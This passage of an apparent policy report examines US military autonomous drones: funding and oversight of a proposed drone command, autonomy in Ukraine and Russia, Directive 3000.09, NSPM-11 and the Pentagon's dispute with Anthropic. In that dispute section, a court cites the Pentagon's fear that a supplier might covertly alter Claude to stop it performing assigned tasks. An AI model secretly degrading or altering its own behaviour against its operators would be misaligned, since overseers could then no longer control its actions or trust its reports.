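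The Pentagon could also move money from other weapons. Hurst told Breaking Defense that officials might ask appropriators to fit the most urgent items into the ordinary budget and put off others until 2028. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer, had suggested in June that the cuts could fall on "exquisite weapons and systems", meaning expensive, advanced ones. Steven Marks, now a lieutenant general, warned that the DAWG would lose momentum if it didn't get "something".

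### Warnings of waste

In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), a former Pentagon official says to "expect a fiasco financially" from AUTOWARCOM. The official was anonymous and gave no estimate, so the remark is weak evidence by itself. The budget documents offer better grounds for concern. In its overview of the $350 billion request, the Pentagon itemises $8 million for a new bomber engine programme and $273 million for five fireboats, but explains the $53.6 billion in five short paragraphs and says further information is classified. Members of Congress with the right clearance can read more, but outside experts can't check whether the prices make sense. Harrison wanted "a better description of what specifically" the DAWG would spend the money on.

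The Pentagon also requested the DAWG's entire $54.6 billion as research and testing money, although nearly $17 billion of it is for buying machines. Congress usually keeps research and purchases in separate accounts, partly so it can see when a weapon is going into production. Combining them lets an office switch quickly from testing a drone to ordering thousands, and makes it harder for Congress to notice the switch.

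Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful government spending, told Turse that the command's purpose, by Hegseth's own admission, was to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". Hegseth did suggest trying weapons on the battlefield where feasible, but the claim about the command's purpose is Murphy's interpretation.

At Quantico, Hegseth made the Pentagon's case that slow buying is dangerous because cheap computing and commercial factories have put precise weapons within many enemies' reach. He compared expensive missiles to "bolts of lightning" and said the military also needs the "steady wind and rain" of large numbers of drones. This is a good argument for buying cheap drones quickly, but it doesn't explain why the public should see so little of the plan for $53.6 billion.

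### Project Meridian

In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, in which Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey would lead a 120-day study of future war. If the study began that day, it will end in late January 2027. Turse reports that the four-paragraph founding memo says little beyond a demand that the United States "dominate" in fields such as AI, autonomy and robotics.

Two of the leaders have a financial interest in the study's conclusions. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes the Altius drones and Lattice software. Musk runs SpaceX, which launches military satellites and sells Starlink communications to the Pentagon. If the study concludes that future forces need swarms run by shared software and linked by satellite, both companies could profit. Gingrich is a former speaker of the House. Turse argues that the project puts contractors in charge of planning the military's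 future and produces "innumerable conflicts of interest".

The Pentagon presents the study as a way to encourage original thinking, and people who build these systems do know things its own planners don't. Eric Schmidt drew similar criticism when he chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board while he still had large holdings in Google's parent company. That board worked under a federal law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and generally open meetings. Meridian's recommendations would be easier to trust if the Pentagon applied the same rules to it, published its leaders' financial interests and kept those leaders out of any purchase that followed. A study can influence what the Pentagon asks companies to build even though it doesn't award contracts.

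### Who keeps the power to check

Turse writes that AUTOWARCOM's purchasing powers are designed to thwart effective oversight. They would let the command avoid some reviews inside the services, but outside auditors would still have jurisdiction over it. Those auditors already examine Special Operations Command, which has similar powers.

- **The armed services committees** set policy, hold hearings and, in the Senate, consider the nominee for commander.
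- **The appropriations committees** control ordinary money and can withhold it the following year. The Senate committee's bill would add new reporting duties for the Pentagon.
- **The Government Accountability Office** audits programmes for Congress and hears complaints from losing bidders. It generally doesn't review awards made under "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes.
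- **The Pentagon's inspector general** investigates waste and fraud, and is already examining drone defences. The president can remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.
- **The Defense Contract Audit Agency** checks what contractors charge, though it sees less when the Pentagon buys a commercial product at a fixed price.

These bodies have a hard job even without a new command, as the Pentagon failed all eight of its department-wide financial audits from 2018 to 2025. If the drone money came through reconciliation, appropriators would lose much of their yearly leverage because the sum would already be in law. Under the Senate's bill they would keep that leverage, but auditors would have to trace drone spending through several services' accounts to find the total cost.

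## What can military drones now do without an operator?

Software can now carry out almost every step of a drone attack, though it does some steps much more reliably than others. Drones in Ukraine routinely use software to navigate, recognise vehicles and follow a target an operator has chosen. Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. They have reportedly killed people in at least two attacks in Ukraine, but the evidence comes from a manufacturer in one case and mostly from Ukrainian officials in the other.

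### From finding the way to choosing a target

| Function | What the software does | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellite signals | Compares the ground below with stored images to work out the drone's position | Routine in Ukraine |
| Recognising objects | Matches shapes in the camera picture to types it has learned, such as tanks | Routine, but less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings |
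| Following a chosen target | Keeps the target in view and steers towards it | In large-scale use |
| Coordinating a group | Shares out tasks and keeps drones from colliding | Useful for planning, with little public evidence of large swarms organising themselves in combat |
| Choosing a target | Searches an area and attacks something that matches a learned type | Tests and a few reported attacks |

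Following a target is easier than choosing one. Once an operator has marked a truck, the software only has to keep finding the same patch of the picture for the last few seconds of flight. To choose the truck without an operator, the software would have to tell a truck from a shed, an army truck from a farmer's, and a truck on an empty road from one beside a bus stop.

Several manufacturers can now supply software for that final stretch. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and its defence innovation agency, Brave1, reported on trials against moving ground targets. Six of the seven companies tested passed and had their products recommended for purchase, according to the Ukrainian news article *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Shpodareva, 2026).

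Recognition is less dependable because the software learns from examples. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, says that software trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly over Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The software might also give no sign of the problem, since it can assign as much confidence to a wrong answer as to a right one.

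Most working coordination software helps people manage drones rather than letting the drones manage themselves. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and coordinates them through a system called Delta. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now shows crews where other drones are flying, helps them avoid collisions and lets them share live video.

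### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

CSIS notes that hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can cut a drone's radio link, as jamming can. The link often fails close to the target, where the enemy has placed its jammers and a diving drone loses radio line of sight. If software can fly the last few hundred metres, a jammer mounted on a tank no longer protects the tank.

The enemy can respond by jamming a wider area, so that the drone loses contact before its operator has found a target. The army using the drone then has to either accept that the drone will probably be wasted or let the software choose the target. Skycutter's drone avoids jamming by using a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits how far it can fly.

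ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but points out that autonomy is also most dangerous when communications are lost, because nobody can call the drone off. Swarming drones that divide up targets usually do so by radio, so a jammer that cuts off the operator may also stop them from coordinating. Several might then attack the same truck.

Armies also want autonomy because drones take a lot of people to operate. CSIS estimates that a strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using live video from its camera, takes three to six people, including an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack.

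### The combat evidence

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters smuggled nearby in lorries. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. If a drone lost its signal, its software could finish the attack by correcting the flight path, ranking the targets it saw and detonating on impact. There is no public count of how many drones lost contact, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed.

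Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, may go further, as it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. Russia began using it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence later described it as autonomous. But that description comes from Russia's enemy and, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya, doesn't show how crews used the drone.

CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's V2U drone is. It writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. This may be partly a matter of definition. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone takes a goal, plans its own route and decides how to strike. A much simpler drone that flies to a location someone has entered and attacks the first tank it recognises would still be an autonomous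 weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

#### The test near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian test took place earlier, around mid-2024, but became public only on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist at an event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and switched to what he called "Terminator mode". They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Crews later sent piloted drones to check the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

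This would be the clearest case so far of a military deliberately sending out machines to choose whom to kill, but Kyiv has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy also supplies this kind of technology, so he benefits if people believe it works. Nobody saw the strikes, so his team inferred the cause of death from what the piloted drones found afterwards. Artillery or other drones on the front line could have caused the deaths instead.

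Even if he is right, the test shows little about how well the drones performed. Three of the ten drones might have hit the two soldiers and the truck while the other seven found nothing, or all ten might have attacked and mostly missed. Ukraine seems to have run the test only once. One academic inferred that it had found human control more effective, but the official prohibition could explain the lack of further tests just as well.

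#### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone, a cheap model called the Molniya, to fly to the station and then choose its final target by itself, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. They say its software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

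The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly good. It was flying in a group of about six drones that had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage. These are small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars and are often used in robots. Nvidia confirmed from photographs what they were and said it does not sell them in Russia but cannot track resales.

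The evidence that the drone was choosing a target is its code. Ukrainian officials say the module was unencrypted and that experts could read which kinds of object the software had learned to attack. The other evidence doesn't prove target selection, because a cruise missile also flies without an operator, and a drone could use a camera and a computer just to compare the ground with stored pictures. Reporters photographed modules from two other drones, but the Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) presents the autonomy as a fact, but it would be more accurate to say that the drone was probably autonomous.

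Kateryna Bondar, a co-author of the CSIS paper, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian autonomous system. On the investigators' account, the drone hit an obstacle on its way to the kind of object it was searching for; it did not mistake a person for a propane tank. Better recognition software would not have prevented that, though a pilot watching the video might have steered round the building, or seen the people and turned away. People chose the petrol station, where civilians were likely to be. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

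Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine has also been using Russian-occupied Crimea to test AI that selects targets independently, with no reported deaths so far. Ukrainian military officials still say that people make the decisions about lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026). Both statements could be true if the tests involve no live attacks or if the officials are describing normal operations. Otherwise, Ukraine is already giving AI more autonomy than its stated policy allows.

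### What the United States has

For decades, the United States has used defensive weapons that select their own targets. Under set conditions, the Phalanx gun on warships, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles can pick out an incoming threat and fire without a person approving each shot. ARI points out that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules that engineers can trace afterwards. They also mainly target fast objects in the sky, which are much easier to find than a soldier in a village.

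In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. The drone, called LUCAS, resembles Iran's Shahed. Central Command has said LUCAS can operate autonomously, but a drone can fly itself to coordinates entered by a person without choosing a target. There is no public report that LUCAS chose its own targets.

AI played a larger part before the launch. ARI cites press reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, to help produce targets at a pace human analysts could not have sustained. Maven sifts drone video and other intelligence and suggests what to strike. According to Small Wars Journal, a person still makes the final decision under current US practice.

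In January 2026 the DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit opened a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator" that would turn a commander's plain-language instructions into orders for a group of different machines. CSIS says this is difficult partly because Maven, a tool for intelligence and targeting, was not designed to direct thousands of drones in real time. Drone makers such as Anduril and AeroVironment also each sell control software that works mainly with their own products, so an Army drone that spots a ship may have no easy way to call in the nearest Navy munition.

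Several newer projects involve boats:

- **Project Whiplash** aims to produce armed jet skis that drive themselves. Just Security names it as a project that could eventually become a fully autonomous weapon.
- **Boats that launch attack drones** were the subject of a July request to industry. The Pentagon wanted them ready to test within 120 days, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon puts out call for robot boats that launch attack drones*. TechRadar's *Pentagon offers $300 million opportunity for drone-launching boats* reports a $100 million competition, with a possible $200 million purchase to follow.
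- **Armed boats that shoot down drones** would protect fleets from cheap attackers. The Pentagon began another 120-day effort to buy and field them in October, according to Johnston (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 120-Day “Sprint” to Field Counter-UAS Armed USVs*.

These projects don't necessarily involve weapons that choose targets, because a boat can steer itself while a person decides whether to fire each shot. Small Wars Journal similarly describes the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft as having more autonomy in sensing and coordination, while a person decides whether to use force.

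There is no public evidence that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets. Just Security found no report of one, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has none. The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring because much of this work is secret, and some drones, like the Altius, may be prevented from selecting their own targets only by their settings.

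### One operator, twenty drones

Anduril advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". Suppose that one person oversees 20 drones and each finds a possible target within the same minute:

60 seconds ÷ 20 drones = 3 seconds per decision

The operator has three seconds to look at a new picture, decide whether the vehicle is military, check for civilians nearby and give an answer. If working out which drone sent the picture takes one second, two seconds are left for the rest. ARI proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. One operator could then handle at most 12 targets a minute, or two if each needed a careful 30-second look.

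Drones that set off together to attack one formation will tend to arrive together, so the operator's decisions come all at once. If the operator took five seconds over each of the 20 targets, the last drone would wait 95 seconds. Flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it would cover about 2.6 kilometres in that time, and whatever it had seen might have moved. The average workload can hide this problem, because the same 20 targets spread evenly over an hour would give the operator three minutes for each.

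If an operator is too overloaded to respond, a semi-autonomous drone, which needs permission to attack, circles or abandons the attack, and the military wastes some of its drones. An operator-supervised drone attacks unless someone stops it, so overload can let a strike go ahead without anyone having reviewed it.

Designers have several answers, such as letting the operator approve a group of targets at once. This turns 20 decisions into one, but it works badly once the group scatters. The orchestrator contest points towards another answer, in which a commander sets the goal and the limits in advance, such as an area, a time window and the types of target allowed. That gives people more time to think, but they have to decide before any drone has seen the target. A person who approved the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in advance could not have known who would be standing near it.

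Designers can also limit the operator's role to the last step. Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that work this way. If all 64 needed approval in the same minute, the operator would have less than a second for each. That may be acceptable when the targets are drones with nobody on board, but it would be much harder to justify if they were trucks.

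The simplest remedy is to add operators. Four people sharing the 20 drones would have 12 seconds for each decision. Even then, each operator would handle five drones, whereas a single drone strike in Ukraine now takes three to six people.

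## Which rules govern weapons that select their own targets?

No US law or Pentagon policy bans weapons that select their own targets. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons and sets standards for designing, testing and using them. President Trump ordered an updated version, due by about 3 September 2026. There is no public report that the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

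The directive is an order from the Pentagon's leaders to their own department, so they can change it without a vote in Congress. It doesn't bind other agencies, and Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2023 that these include the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat, including those not meant to kill. It excludes unarmed drones, cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. A small attack drone that a pilot steers into a tank over a fibre-optic cable is probably in the last of these groups. Adding software that takes over for the final dive makes it a semi-autonomous weapon, which the directive covers.

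Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive does not cover early research either, according to Breaking Defense. The requirement for approval before fielding does not apply to tests, exercises or experiments, but it does apply to prototypes that units use in real operations, so Hegseth's faster ways of buying drones do not avoid it. His suggestion of trying weapons on the battlefield would be harder to classify, because a combat trial is both an experiment and an operation.

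### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three officials before formal development starts, and of three officials again before units receive it.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
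| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual controls and training |
| Control of failures | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | Someone is monitoring for changes in conditions or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
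| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The Army would need neither approval for a loitering munition that attacks only tanks an operator has marked. If the manufacturer then developed software for the Army that let the munition search an area and choose a tank itself, the Army would need both, even though the aircraft is the same. If the Army later wanted to use the munition in towns, or against trucks, it would need another review if the change went substantially beyond what the reviewers had approved.

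This is strict on paper, but the office that wants the weapon has to recognise that it needs a review. A working group of officials can advise on that question if a service or agency asks. The need for a review also depends on what the Pentagon intends, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone like the Altius, whose software may be able to select targets, could be exempt as long as the Pentagon intends an operator to make each decision. Commanders would then need approval to use or modify it differently.

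### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and drone boats on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

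The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that fire at "materiel", or equipment. The Phalanx gun qualifies when it shoots at a missile approaching a warship. A gun that guarded a base by choosing which soldiers to shoot would need the reviews, even with an operator watching. So would a supervised swarm that hunted tanks, because it would be attacking rather than defending. Some of the boats the Pentagon now wants would shoot down drones to protect a fleet, and those could probably use an exemption if an operator can stop them.

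In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary may waive the senior reviews if any of the officials who conduct them asks. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The general rules on design, testing and the law of war still apply, so a weapon that skips the reviews should still have gone through realistic tests. The latest NDAA also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

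There is little public evidence of how well the reviews work. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that, before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process. The Pentagon may not have been building weapons that needed it, or offices may have designed and categorized their weapons to stay exempt. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson declined that September to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress may know more, since the Pentagon must report to the defence committees each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

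### What "human judgment" requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this refers broadly to human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require a person to approve each attack, as many people believe it does. For example, a commander could study a valley, conclude that only enemy armour is there, set a time limit and launch a drone that selects which tank to attack. The commander could meet the standard even though nobody approved the drone's choice of tank.

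Senior officers and officials have misread this too. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a lethal decision against another human needed a human in the process, and that this was "well within our current policies". CSIS pointed out that he was wrong. Five years later a Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official may have been describing current practice, but the Pentagon could change it without changing the directive.

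The US government defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper, saying that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. This flexibility is reasonable for a Phalanx crew, who have seconds to stop a missile and exercise most of their judgment when they decide to switch the gun on. But it also lets officials call almost any arrangement appropriate, and outsiders have no fixed standard for showing that they are wrong. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that studies weapons policy, noted in 2023 that the revision had again left the phrase unexplained.

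The directive's more specific rules may constrain the military more. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The weapon's controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take.

### The tanks that scatter

Even the specific rules don't clearly settle Just Security's example, in which a drone swarm is sent to attack a "particular formation" of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the tanks moved at 20 kilometres an hour for the 20 minutes after they were spotted by reconnaissance, each could be up to 6.7 kilometres from where it started, anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. Other tanks, possibly including friendly ones, could also be in that circle.

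The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch because an operator has selected a specific target group. Whether it is still semi-autonomous on arrival depends on how the drones look for their targets.

If a surveillance drone has followed each tank and passes on its position, the swarm is still attacking the targets the operator selected. If the drones instead attack anything that looks like a tank, they are choosing their own targets. The directive is fairly clear about this, because "a general class of targets or a specific type of target" does not count as a specific group. The swarm would then be acting as an autonomous weapon and would have needed the senior reviews.

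An intermediate case is harder to classify. Suppose reconnaissance counted ten tanks of one model, and the drones search nearby woods and find seven of that model. These are probably from the original ten. The directive requires a "discrete group", but it does not specify whether tanks still count as a group after they separate, or how certain the match must be.

The closest guidance is for fire-and-forget missiles. Crews must use procedures that maximise the probability that only selected targets are in the missile's view when its seeker switches on. They can do this fairly well for a missile that searches a small area for a few seconds, but they have much less control over what a swarm will find in 140 square kilometres. The directive also sets no minimum probability, so a crew could follow it and still have only an even chance of attacking the right tanks.

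The limits on time and area offer a safer answer. If the commander meant to strike a formation within one square kilometre, the drones can no longer do that, so they should stop the attack or request new instructions. If the enemy is jamming their radios, they should stop. But a commander who expects tanks to move may allow a wide area and two hours, and the drones would then be within their limits if they attacked something other than the intended formation. Similar swarms could therefore comply with the policy in one brigade and breach it in another, depending on the limits each commander wrote down.

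Officials also classify a weapon before units receive it, based on how they intend crews to use it, but the tanks scatter later, during the battle. A swarm could leave base as a semi-autonomous weapon and become an autonomous one on the way, without anyone changing a setting.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to turn the military into what he called an "AI-first" fighting force. It included a new contract term requiring suppliers to let the Pentagon put their AI models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

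This matters for weapons because the directive is a policy, not a law. If Hegseth relaxed it, suppliers who had accepted the new term would already have agreed to some uses the directive now restricts, because those uses would still be lawful. A company that wanted a lasting limit on autonomous weapons would have to write it into its own contract.

In March, Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. This was probably wrong. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy on 26 March, and in June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which would make little sense if the strategy had already replaced its central rule.

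### The dispute with Anthropic

The contract term led to a public break with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked the Pentagon about its use of Claude, and officials worried that the company might try to restrict that use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

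The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow access for all lawful purposes. The company was reportedly willing to relax its usage policy but refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but argued that today's most advanced AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

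Pentagon officials did not want a supplier to be able to block a mission that the law and the chain of command allowed, especially during a war. CSIS shares part of this concern and argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones so that it does not depend on "CEO-level decisions". Anthropic could answer that a manufacturer knows its product's faults and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe.

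Both positions are defensible, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract and used another supplier. It signed a deal with OpenAI, but on 27 February Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. This label bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon can argue that ending its own contract would not have been enough, because a contractor's software may end up in military systems.

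Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal rules. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation illegal. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

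On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and no later ruling appears to have changed this.

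The dispute had little immediate effect on weapons, because the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's limit was also narrow, covering weapons that select and attack targets "with no human involvement", according to Human Rights Watch. If the contract had worked that way, Claude could have directed a swarm while an officer watched, even though the Pentagon defines such a swarm as autonomous. The limit also allowed the target lists that Claude reportedly helped produce during the war with Iran, since people made the final decisions.

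### What NSPM-11 changes

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while the Anthropic cases were still in court. It covers AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies, and several provisions are relevant to weapons.

| Provision | What it orders | Possible effect on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2(a) and (b) | Remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial AI | Shorter reviews, if officials treat the present ones as unnecessary |
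| Section 2(c) | Ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company can disable it or secretly alter it | New standards for weapons software, and less power for suppliers |
| Section 3(a) | Update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year | New rules, which the Pentagon may then revise often |
| Section 3(b) | End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year | A risk for suppliers that insist on their own limits |
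| Section 3(d) | Issue a classified annex within 90 days | Some of the rules may be secret |
| Section 4(a) | Change buying processes within 120 days to bring in the newest models from several suppliers | Less dependence on one company |
| Section 5(f) | Submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days | More consistent evidence for reviewers |

The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to weaken human judgment, but it does not include the phrase "human judgment" either. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned clients that the update could change the American approach "radically". That is possible, but the memorandum would also allow a cautious update.

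It defines controllability as the "ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary, which might even lead to a stricter rule. If this requirement applies during the flight, a drone that has lost its radio link and is choosing its own target fails, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The drone could pass if engineers only have to study the results afterwards and correct the software before the next mission. The Pentagon would have to choose between these readings, and its choice could decide whether the military may use autonomous weapons where enemies jam communications, which is where it most wants them.

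Section 2(d), on accountability, makes commanders "at every level of command" responsible for meeting obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It does not mention civilians in a war zone, whose protection would still come from the law of war and the directive.

### The update that has not appeared

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it, or published it without any press coverage. The defence committees should know, because the Pentagon must notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

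The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and whether the DAWG had staff working on civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily built American drone into killing civilians in an allied country, because that country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked for answers by 26 June, but none appear to be public.

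Horowitz was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own side, but they also want weapons quickly, and Horowitz was defending a text he had worked on. He also thought Congress should codify the human role in decisions to use force. A bill now before the Senate would partly do so.

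Hegseth's planned command gives the Pentagon another reason to revise the directive. It currently makes the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for designing weapons properly, testing them and having lawyers review them. Other combatant commands are responsible mainly for using weapons as approved. If AUTOWARCOM gains the power to develop and buy its own drones, the directive should give it the same duties as Special Operations Command. Otherwise, it could develop drones without being clearly responsible for their proper design, testing and legal review.

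### Should the rules cover software that directs strikes?

CSIS wants the update to cover both weapons and the software that commands them. It argues that software directing a group of drones will soon meet the directive's test for an autonomous weapon, because it will combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike without an operator. CSIS would apply that test in the same way whether the software runs on a drone or on a server hundreds of miles away.

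When a program assigns a drone to a particular truck, the drone attacks only that truck. An official who looked at the drone alone might therefore class it as semi-autonomous, even though no person selected the truck. Reviewers could approve every drone in the fleet without examining the program that selects the targets.

Just Security argues for a narrower revision that would keep the present categories, explain how tightly an operator must define a target group, and state where AI programs that plan and carry out military actions belong. Stable definitions help companies, Congress and allies understand one another, and a complete rewrite could reopen arguments the existing terms have settled. A broad definition could also send many planning tools to the same few senior officials. CSIS's suggestion to cover any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill" risks this, because it might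 include a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

The narrower approach could deal with the truck. The directive already defines an operator as a person, and the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include related equipment. The Pentagon could specify that drones and the software that assigns their targets count as one weapon system. If no person selected the target or target group, the whole system would then be autonomous and would need the senior reviews unless an exemption applied.

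Software that only recommends targets is harder to classify. CSIS's broad wording, about actions that can lead to a kill, would cover it, but the formal definition CSIS proposes would not, because it is limited to agents that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Just Security asks the Pentagon to clarify how such software should be classified. Under the present definitions, a person who approves each strike has, at least formally, selected the target, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous even if the approval took two seconds. Gallego asked in his letter about friendly fire caused by such recommendations. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by setting a minimum for the time and information a person must have before accepting a suggested target.

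## How are autonomous weapons tested before use?

The Pentagon tests autonomous weapons in simulation and on ranges, and then with ordinary troops in conditions meant to resemble combat. These tests are good at finding common faults but much worse at showing that a dangerous fault, such as attacking the wrong vehicle, is rare enough. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a maximum error rate. Its 2023 policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), calls only for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

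### Developmental and operational testing

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specifications. For a loitering munition, they might measure how far away its software can recognise a tank and whether it breaks off an attack when the crew orders it to. They control the conditions and change one at a time, which makes a fault easier to trace.

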